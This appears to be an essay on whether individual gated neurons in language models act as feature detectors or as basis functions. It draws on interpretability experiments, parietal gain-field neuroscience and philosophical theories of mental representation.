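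Shabalin and Piotrowski also give a geometric reason why strong responses look simple. When the gate is well open, a SwiGLU or GEGLU neuron is approximately the product (w·x)(v·x). If w and v are perpendicular and equally long, the product is largest for inputs halfway between them, along v + w. The most negative response with an open gate is to inputs along w − v. Shabalin and Piotrowski therefore treat each neuron as two features with different input directions. Multiplication makes each feature selective. Turning the input 30° from the best direction, towards w or v, halves the response, whereas a ReLU neuron would keep 87% of its response after the same turn. Double checking, in which both factors test for one concept, has this geometry, but so does a product of two unrelated signals.

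Other researchers have found neurons with several triggers. *NeuronScope* (2026) argues that a single description of such a neuron ends up as a vague generalisation, and instead groups its triggers into separate modes. Choi and colleagues found "bible" neurons that were active on passages unrelated to the Bible.

The neuron that usually removes "again" from the stream is harder to read as a feature detector. It is often strongly positive on punctuation before words such as "meanwhile" or "instead", which fits a role in ruling out "again". But Gerstner and Schütze found no obvious connection between "again" and the text that produced the neuron's most negative activity. They suggest that unrelated features sometimes push the stream in the direction opposite to "again", and that the neuron corrects for this. If so, the neuron has a clear function, but naming a property of the text that it detects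 would be misleading.

### Do neurons have the effects their descriptions suggest?

Researchers can't infer a neuron's effect on the model's output from what activates it, so they have to intervene on its activity. In their study of verbs, Arora and colleagues let a small group of neurons vary as normal and fixed every other neuron at its average activity. About 200 neurons, counting a neuron separately at each position in the sentence, were enough to preserve nearly all of the model's preference for the correct verb form. Fixing only those 200 removed nearly all of it. A similar number of sparse autoencoder features did equally well.

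A small group of neurons can carry out a computation without any of them being a feature detector. The four angle-adding neurons would form a perfect circuit, though none of them detects the sum. The experiment is evidence against the idea that the model spreads every computation over a large fraction of its neurons, which is a separate question from whether those neurons are basis functions or feature detectors.

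A second experiment is more useful here because it used descriptions of the neurons. Arora and colleagues asked the chat version of the model questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" Their method found 257 influential neurons for the Dallas question. Using descriptions from Choi and colleagues' database, they picked out 23 by hand and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". For five of the six groups, changing the group's activity changed the model's top answer in a way that fitted the group's label. For example, suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capitals of other states.

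They then took the most influential neuron in the "say a capital" group, whose description is about the word "is" in sentences about state capitals, and multiplied its activity by factors between 0 and 2 on 50 questions about state capitals. In most of them, scaling this one neuron could switch the top answer from the capital to the state, for example from "Austin" to "Texas".

This neuron meets both requirements for a detector, at least in these sentences. Since all 50 questions had the same form, the experiment doesn't show whether the neuron has other triggers or effects elsewhere. Arora and colleagues also chose the neuron for its influence, so we can't infer how common such neurons are.

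Intervening on a neuron in only one context could mislead us about its role, even if the effect looked specific. In the four-neuron circuit, silencing sin r × sin e at r = 30° and e = 20° lowers the circuit's answer for the sum from 50° to 43°, as if the neuron made a small correction. At r = e = 80°, silencing it lowers the answer from 160° to 85°. The size of the effect depends on both angles, so a researcher who tested only one pair might infer a role that the neuron doesn't have at other angles.

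Shabalin and Piotrowski tested whether the strongest responses, which are the easiest to describe, are also the ones that matter to the model. They kept only the strongest neurons for each token, about 50 of them. In Gemma 3 4B, this alone reconstructed the layer's output less accurately than a constant guess at its average. After they trained a linear map to correct the result, the model's predictions stayed closer to the original than they did with a transcoder, though the reconstruction was still worse. Strong responses therefore contain much of what the predictions depend on. The weaker ones also contribute, since discarding them did serious damage until the linear map compensated.

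### Neurons that work in groups

The basis-function reading needs evidence that groups of neurons explain something their individual members don't. In *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*, Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025) looked for groups of neurons active together in Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 2B and GPT-2 Small. They treated each group's pattern of activity as one feature, and most of these patterns responded more to sentences about their concept than to neutral sentences. Adding such patterns to the model's activations steered its text towards the concept more effectively than sparse autoencoder features did.

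The same neurons often took part in related features. For example, the features for different days of the week shared a core of neurons, and each day also had neurons of its own. This pattern fits both readings. The neurons could be building blocks with several uses, or they could be detectors of different breadth, with a core neuron detecting any day of the week and another detecting only Monday. Shared neurons are evidence against the detector reading only if they have no sensible description of their own.

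Two-word phrases are a clearer problem for the feature-detector reading. Shabalin and Piotrowski tested 1,500 phrases. For each one, they used a probe to choose the most useful transcoder feature and the most useful neuron, then checked the text that activated each most strongly. The chosen feature responded to its phrase in 75.6% of cases and the chosen neuron in almost none. Yet the neurons could separate examples with the phrase from examples without it, with an average score of 0.988, where 1 is perfect. A neuron can therefore carry useful information about a phrase without being a detector for it. Shabalin and Piotrowski caution that such probes can be accurate even when the chosen feature or neuron doesn't represent the concept.

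*Sparsely gated tiny linear experts* (Schug, June 2026) replaces the MLP layers of transformers with a large pool of neurons that have no nonlinear function of their own. For each token, a gating network scores all the neurons and selects the best eight, and a full layer runs several such selections in parallel. The layer then multiplies each selected neuron's weighted sum by its score. This design makes each neuron a separate specialist, but it may not settle how to read the neurons, because a selected neuron still computes a product of two quantities that depend on the same input.

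The design was competitive with standard layers for the same amount of computation. Adding a nonlinear function to the neurons raised perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 18.2 to between 20.6 and 21.1, so selecting the neurons seems to supply all the nonlinearity the layer needs.

Schug's evidence on meaning comes from combinations of neurons. Schug compared the sets of neurons that the gate selected for different words in a four-layer model trained on simple stories. Names formed clusters near pronouns, and punctuation formed separate clusters. The combination selected for "dog" resembled those selected for other animals, but the combination for "wore" had no close or meaningful match. Schug then ran the model on a sentence such as "The turtle was", using the neuron scores from a sentence about a different noun. This shifted the predicted adjective only moderately towards the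 one associated with the other noun. The result fits the idea that neurons can be interpreted in combination, but Schug didn't test whether they can also be interpreted alone.

A model's design also affects how easy its neurons are to describe. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) limits how many neurons can be active at once. In a classification test based on automated descriptions, where guessing scores 0.5, its neurons averaged 0.866. Neurons in a conventional dense model with the same prediction error averaged 0.605, and widening that model to match the sparse one raised the average only to 0.667.

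### The answer varies by neuron and layer

The results for Llama suggest that a single layer can contain both kinds of neuron. In layers 14 to 18 and 30 to 31, the distribution of scores for Choi and colleagues' neuron descriptions had two peaks, so some neurons were easy to describe and others weren't, with fewer in between. Average scores fell from layer 1 to layer 11 and then rose again.

Shabalin and Piotrowski found a related pattern in transcoders. They call a transcoder feature a neuron feature if its input and output directions both closely match those of one MLP neuron. Across 13 transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models, neuron features were rare in early layers but made up about half of all active features in late ones. This result is also relevant to whether the neurons are replaceable, because a transcoder learns from a layer's inputs and outputs without access to its hidden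 neurons. That information could never identify the neurons in the angle-adding layer, but in layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, between 78% and 93% of neurons had a matching transcoder feature, depending on dictionary size.

Neuron features were also much more reproducible. With a dictionary of 32,000 features, 94% of neuron features had a close match in a second transcoder trained from a different starting point, compared with about 9% of the other features. Most neurons in that layer therefore don't look arbitrary or interchangeable. But with a dictionary of a million features, slightly more than half of the features that recurred matched no single neuron, so neurons aren't the only stable structure. Also, in the same layer, a neuron feature was typically active only about a third as often as its neuron, so the match covers only part of what the neuron does.

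The detector reading therefore has its best support for strong responses in later layers. For weaker responses and early layers, the evidence against single descriptions is better than the evidence for a basis. Four measurements on the same neuron would help to decide between them:

| Measurement | Expected of a detector | Expected of a basis function |
|---|---|---|
| Use its description to predict activity at every level | Works throughout the range | Works mainly near the top |
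| Compare its contribution to a readout with those of other neurons | They mostly add up | They often cancel |
| Silence it in many different contexts | The effect fits the description each time | The effect depends on the other neurons |
| Retrain the model from a new starting point | A neuron with the same description returns | The readouts return, but with different neurons |

We can measure cancellation by dividing the size of a readout's total by the sum of the sizes of its individual contributions. A ratio of 1 means no cancellation. For cos(r + e) at the angles in the first table, the ratio is 0.643/(0.814 + 0.171) = 0.65 for the four-neuron set and 0.643/(1.284 + 0.641) = 0.33 for the three-neuron set. A low ratio doesn't by itself show that the neurons are basis functions, since a detector for evidence against a word would also cancel some evidence for it. But a low ratio across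 many inputs would be a reason not to interpret the neurons one at a time.

If an earlier neuron in a language model has output vector u and a later neuron has reading vector p, the later neuron gives the earlier one a weight of p·u (ignoring normalisation and the layers in between). Researchers can therefore calculate these ratios from the model's weights and recorded activity, without training anything new.

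Retraining the language model is the most direct test of whether the neurons are replaceable, but it also takes the most compute. Shabalin and Piotrowski's comparison of starting points is only a partial substitute, because both transcoders imitated the same trained layer. The comparison shows that other methods can find that layer's neurons again, but a second language model might have learned different neurons that serve the same readouts.

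## Does a basis-function neuron represent anything on its own?

A bilinear neuron with an activity of 6 may have multiplied 2 by 3, 1 by 6, or −2 by −3. A parietal neuron's firing rate is similarly ambiguous because a faint stimulus with a high gain can produce the same rate as a bright stimulus with a low gain. The problem also arises in the prefrontal cortex, where many neurons respond to several aspects of a task at once. *Revisiting Persistent Neuronal Activity During Covert Spatial Attention* notes that experimenters can't unambiguously assign a given firing rate to the state of any one aspect.

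A second neuron can remove the ambiguity. Suppose two neurons have the same receptive field, but as the eyes turn right, the first neuron's gain g rises from 0 to 1 while the second's falls from 1 to 0. If s is the strength of the stimulus, the first neuron's activity is s × g and the second's is s × (1 − g).

| Stimulus strength s | Gain g | First neuron | Second neuron | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
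| 8 | 0.75 | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| 12 | 0.5 | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| 24 | 0.25 | 6 | 18 | 24 |

The first neuron's activity is 6 in every row, but the two neurons' activities always add up to the strength of the stimulus, and the first neuron's share of that sum equals the gain. A later stage could get the strength from a weighted sum, but it would have to divide to get the gain. The two neurons together therefore carry information that neither carries alone. It is less clear whether the 6 represents anything by itself.

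### One meaning, several or none

The simplest theory of representation is that a neuron represents whatever reliably causes it to fire. This leads to the disjunction problem. Egan's *How to Think about Mental Content* discusses the well-known example of a frog that snaps at any small dark thing moving in its visual field. The thing is usually a fly, but the frog also snaps at BB pellets. If the frog's neurons represent whatever causes them to fire, they represent "fly or BB", and a frog that snaps at a pellet hasn't made a mistake. Many philosophers reject this result because they think a state can't represent anything unless it can also misrepresent.

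A given level of activity in a gain-field neuron has many more possible causes. In Pouget and Sejnowski's model, the unit with its receptive field at 12° and its half-way point at 0° has an activity of 0.50 when a flash appears 12° right of gaze and the eyes point straight ahead. With the eyes 12.4° to the right, a flash 30° right of gaze also gives 0.50, and so does a flash 6° left of gaze. Relative to the head, the three flashes are about 12°, 42° and 6° to the right. Every level of activity, including 0.50, can come from infinitely many combinations of flash position and eye position.

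We could say that the neuron represents only its preferred place on the retina and treat the effect of eye position as a disturbance. That would give the neuron a single meaning, but the head-centred readout depends on the effect of eye position. We could instead accept the whole list as the meaning, but that would make error impossible, as it does for the frog. Or we could say that only the population has a determinate meaning.

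The list has one advantage over "fly or BB" because all its members satisfy a single equation, hᵢ(r, e) = 0.50, and in Egan's theory a state can represent a mathematical value.

### Content as mathematics

Egan distinguishes a mechanism's mathematical content from its cognitive content. The mathematical content comes from the function the mechanism computes, with its inputs representing the function's arguments and its outputs representing the function's values. A theorist adds cognitive content, such as "edge" or "hand position", to explain how computing that function helps an animal see or grasp things. Egan calls this a gloss and does not count it as part of the theory proper. In her *precis of Deflating Mental Representation*, a summary of her 2025 book, she holds that the same kind of state could have had a different content or none at all.

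On this account, a gain-field neuron on its own represents the number 0.50, as the value of a Gaussian multiplied by a sigmoid. This content is determinate, but it has nothing to do with flashes or eyes. If we want a content that does, we have to choose one for practical reasons. Egan thinks it is pointless to look for the single correct content in the frog's case. She also points out that when a state has too many causes, a theorist may choose a content closer to the sense organ. For example, one structure in David Marr's theory of vision can result from a change in depth, surface orientation, illumination or reflectance, so a theorist may prefer to say that it represents a sharp change of intensity in the image.

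One of Egan's examples is Shadmehr and Wise's theory of reaching. In this theory, the posterior parietal cortex calculates where the hand is in eye-centred coordinates. The brain then subtracts this from the target's position and converts the difference into changes in joint angles. Egan notes that a mariner who knows the way from port to ship and from port to buried treasure could use the same subtraction to plot a course to the treasure.

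Her distinction helps describe the errors that a slow gain field would cause. When a readout puts the cup in the wrong place because the gain is out of date, the circuit has still added its inputs correctly, so it has made no mathematical error. The circuit misrepresents the cup only relative to the task of reaching for it.

Mace and Roskies, in *Vehicle realism, content pragmatism*, object that scientists can't separate the mathematics from the gloss so cleanly. Before scientists can say which function a neural state computes, they have to choose a physical state to study, and they do this by looking for activity that correlates with something, such as a feature of the stimulus. They may later revise that choice, for example from a single cell to a population. Gain fields illustrate this. Pouget and Sejnowski report that few parietal cells outside one small area have head-centred receptive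 fields, so a researcher looking for head-centred position would have a reason to switch from cells to populations. That reason comes from the content, which Egan leaves outside the theory. Shagrir, in *On Egan's Conception of Computation*, likewise argues that computation and content may be more closely linked than she allows.

### Computing a function and being about something

*On Facing up to the Semantic Challenge* recounts a more basic problem, which Grush (2001) raised against a definition of computation from Churchland, Koch and Sejnowski, the last of whom also co-wrote the basis-function theory. They had proposed that a physical system computes a function if we can map its physical inputs and outputs onto the function's in a revealing way. Grush replied that this would count far too many things as computers, including the solar system, which moves in accordance with Newton's laws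 but doesn't calculate anything.

Grush called this kind of match between a physical process and an algorithm "a-semantics". He argued that neuroscience needs "e-semantics", in which variables inside the brain correspond to variables in the environment and the brain uses them as stand-ins. By this standard, a neuron doesn't represent anything just because its activity equals a Gaussian times a sigmoid.

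A population fits e-semantics better than a single neuron does. In Pouget and Sejnowski's model, each combination of retinal position and eye position produces a different pattern of activity across the 121 units, so the patterns can correspond one to one with the combinations. A single unit has the same activity for infinitely many combinations.

Correspondence isn't enough either, because it is so common. NeuWrite West's *What does it mean to represent?*, which discusses Grush's argument alongside Zipser and Andersen's network, gives the example of a coffee mug. The mug's surface temperature carries information about the room and about how much coffee is left, but the mug represents neither. One remedy is to count a state as a representation only if natural selection favoured it because it carries the information. Under this rule, pressure-sensitive cells in an animal's feet represent the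 ground, because they evolved to provide information about it, but not a large meal, even though they fire more after one. The rule also has the awkward consequence that if lightning struck a swamp and happened to assemble an exact copy of you, the copy's brain would represent nothing, because it would have no evolutionary history.

Grush's requirement that the brain use its states to stand in for something is therefore essential, and it needs an explanation of what that use is.

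### The job of a representation

Anyone who says that a physical state is a representation has to explain how it serves as one in the system it belongs to. Ramsey (2007) calls this the job-description challenge in *Representation Reconsidered*. It is a different task from saying what the state's content is.

Ramsey denies that a state does this job just by responding reliably to a stimulus and then influencing other states. He would call such a state a relay circuit or a causal mediator. Akagi (2018), in *Representation Re-construed*, summarises Ramsey's target, the "receptor notion", as the view that a state represents whatever regularly and reliably causes it. This view is supposed to justify saying that cells in V1 represent edges, but it would also imply that a Venus flytrap has representations, because its trap responds reliably to prey.

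Ramsey does accept some representations, including the parts of an internal model that a system uses to solve a problem. An example is a family tree used to work out how two people are related. Each part of the model stands in for a part of what it models, and we couldn't explain how the system gets its answers without mentioning what the parts stand in for.

A single gain-field neuron fits the description of a relay well. A flash and an eye position cause its activity, which then helps cause activity elsewhere. If anything here represents something, it is more likely to be the population, which the readouts use as a whole.

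Pouget and Sejnowski held that the population contains several frames of reference with equal status. Even the retinotopic frame, in which each unit's receptive field is already defined, has to be recovered by a weighted sum, like the head-centred one. They described the number of potential frames as infinite, while each output extracts only the one its behaviour needs. Andersen (1998) similarly wrote that parietal neurons code a target's location relative to the eye, head, body and world simultaneously, and that the result depends on how the population is sampled.

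This raises the question of whether basis-function neurons represent locations in reference frames that no later area extracts. If a location counted as represented whenever some decoder could recover it, gain fields would be unnecessary, because a sufficiently complicated decoder could combine separate retinal and eye-position signals. With gain fields, a weighted sum is enough to recover the location.

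### How many readouts can a population support?

According to *New insights on single-neuron selectivity in the era of population-level approaches*, Rigotti and colleagues (2013) introduced the term "mixed selectivity" for neurons in the prefrontal cortex that encode a combination of variables. They analysed recordings from monkeys performing a memory task. *Distributed processing of color and form in the visual cortex* explains that the population's activity had a higher dimensionality when neurons responded to nonlinear mixtures of conditions than when they responded to one condition or a linear mixture. Dimensionality is the smallest number of coordinates that can specify all the activity patterns. As it increases, the number of ways a linear readout can sort the patterns into two groups grows exponentially.

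For example, suppose two variables, a and b, are each 0 or 1, and a later neuron has to fire when exactly one of them is 1. No weighted sum of a and b with a single threshold can do this. Adding a neuron that computes a + b doesn't help, because the weighted sum could already include that. But a neuron that computes the product ab solves the problem, since a + b − 2ab is 1 when exactly one variable is 1, and 0 otherwise.

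The table shows the number of ways to sort all the combinations of a few such variables into two groups. The third column shows how many of these a weighted sum with one threshold can achieve when the neurons are linear in the variables. The last column shows how many it can achieve when the population also includes every product of two or more variables.

| Variables | Possible sortings | Linear neurons | With all products |
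|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16 | 14 | 16 |
| 3 | 256 | 104 | 256 |
| 4 | 65,536 | 1,882 | 65,536 |

A single bilinear layer provides only products of pairs. With three variables, these products, together with the single variables and a constant, allow 254 of the 256 sortings. The other two depend on whether the number of 1s is odd or even.

These counts ignore noise, and noise makes some of the sortings unreliable in practice. Johnston, Palmer and Freedman (2020), in *Nonlinear mixed selectivity supports reliable neural computation*, argue that nonlinear mixing may also help the brain transmit information reliably with unreliable neurons. If so, the brain might mix signals for this reason even if it had little need for flexible readouts.

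Parietal neurons show nonlinear mixing in tasks that involve memory as well as gaze. *More Prominent Nonlinear Mixed Selectivity in the Dorsolateral Prefrontal than Posterior Parietal Cortex* (Dang, Li and colleagues, 2022) reports it in areas 7a and LIP during a working-memory task, though less often than in the prefrontal cortex.

High dimensionality doesn't show that individual neurons lack meaning. *Using fMRI to examine nonlinear mixed selectivity tuning to task and category* points out that a "grandmother" cell, which responds to one combination of features but to none of them alone, also has nonlinear mixed selectivity. The neuron that computes ab is useful to many readouts, and we can also label it "a and b".

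### Is usefulness to readouts enough?

Heemskerk (2025), in *Decoding Cognitive Neuroscience*, gives the best argument that being useful to readouts counts as representing something. He limits a state's content to what later parts of the system can decode from it, which excludes information that only an experimenter can extract, for instance with a more powerful decoder than the brain has. On this view, any change in the content the system decodes should change how well it performs a task or how it performs it.

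His main example against Egan is a study of monkey neurons that respond to faces. Chang and Tsao (2017) described each face with 25 numbers for shape and 25 for appearance, such as skin texture. Some cells were tuned mainly to shape and others mainly to appearance, but they all computed a weighted sum of the 50 numbers. Heemskerk concludes that we need the content to tell the two types apart, because they compute the same mathematical function. Egan could reply that different weights make different functions. Heemskerk answers that the weights would look arbitrary if we didn't know which aspects of a face they correspond to.

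His criterion implies that a gain-field population represents head-centred location if a later area has suitable weights and uses them. Ward (2026) proposes that a state that directs behaviour is a representation only if it can be separated from particular behaviours. A population that could guide either the eyes or the hand seems to meet this condition, since its activity doesn't determine which will move.

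A defender of Ramsey can reply that all this is still causation. Feeding ten circuits instead of one doesn't make a relay a representation. Saying that a later area "decodes" a location may only mean that a weighted sum of the population's activity affects that area. High dimensionality doesn't show that the neurons represent anything either, because we can calculate it from a list of firing rates without knowing what they are about, and a random set of nonlinear neurons can also have it. According to Sprevak's review of Ramsey's book, Ramsey expects that cognitive science could replace most talk of representations with talk of relays or dispositions and continue much as before.

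Usefulness alone therefore doesn't meet Ramsey's demand. A population of neurons would come closer if the brain used its activity as a model, to stand in for something that wasn't currently affecting those neurons. The best candidate is in parietal cortex, where Morris, Bremmer and Krekelberg found that a weighted sum of neural activity could predict eye position up to about 100 milliseconds ahead. If a later area used this signal to plan a movement before the eyes reached that position, it would be hard to argue that the neurons were merely relaying where the eyes were. But the experimenters chose the weights, and we don't know whether any part of the brain uses similar ones.

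There is some indirect behavioural evidence that the brain uses the combination of retinal and eye-position signals. Pouget and Sejnowski cite a 1973 experiment by Mayhew in which people looked back and forth between a spiral turning clockwise on their right and one turning counterclockwise on their left. When the spirals stopped, each appeared to turn the opposite way, so the direction of the illusion depended on where the person was looking. Adaptation in neurons that respond to retinal signals alone couldn't easily explain this. The result doesn't show which neurons are responsible, or that they serve as a model in Ramsey's sense.

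### What carries over to gated neurons

Ramsey's doubts began with artificial networks. As a graduate student in San Diego in the mid-1980s, he asked researchers how their networks' nodes and connections functioned as representations, and was often told, "what else could they be doing?" His argument applies to transformers with little change. A hidden neuron that is active on "Ireland" and promotes "Dublin" responds reliably to something and influences what follows, but in his view that makes it a relay rather than a representation.

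Egan's theory also applies to gated neurons, since, as Shagrir notes, she allows for computation in neural networks. We even know exactly which function a gated neuron computes. The activity of a bilinear neuron represents the value of (w·x)(v·x), just as a parietal neuron's activity represents the value of a Gaussian times a sigmoid. But we can learn no more about Ireland from a value of 6 than we can about a flash from a value of 0.50.

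Arguments that depend on biology are harder to apply to language models. *Representation Re-construed* defends the receptor notion against Ramsey, but only for systems that we think of as organisms, and most people don't think of a language model that way. Language models also have no biological evolutionary history. Training could perhaps take the place of natural selection, because it adjusts the weights to improve the model's predictions, but that parallel would need an argument.

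Grush's e-semantics faces a different difficulty. *On Facing up to the Semantic Challenge* objects that some contents aren't physical features of the environment. Brown surfaces, for example, may have nothing physical in common apart from how they affect animals with colour vision. This is a minor worry for the position of a cup relative to the head, but a serious one for the OLMo neuron that responds when "well" is already a likely next word, because that neuron tracks a state of the model's own prediction.

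Heemskerk's criterion is easier to apply to a transformer than to a brain, because we know the weights of the later layers. In a layer of the size Shazeer trained, the down-projection discards at least 1,280 of the 2,048 dimensions of the hidden activity, so they have no effect on anything later. A researcher who trained a decoder on all 2,048 activities might find information in the lost dimensions, but by this criterion the neurons wouldn't represent it.

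The criterion also applies when different factors give the same product. A neuron with an activity of 6 adds 6u to the residual stream whether its factors were 2 and 3 or 1 and 6. Later layers receive the same contribution either way, so for them the neuron can't represent which pair produced it. They can still recover that information from other neurons, or from the stream itself, because the layer only adds to the stream.

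Some gated neurons may nevertheless represent something on their own. Scaling Arora and colleagues' "say a capital" neuron often changed the model's answer, the kind of difference Heemskerk requires, at least for questions of that form. By contrast, a neuron that computes sin r × sin e contributes to the cosine of a sum only when a readout combines it with cos r × cos e. Both neurons multiply, so whether a neuron represents something on its own depends on how later layers use its output rather than on the multiplication itself.
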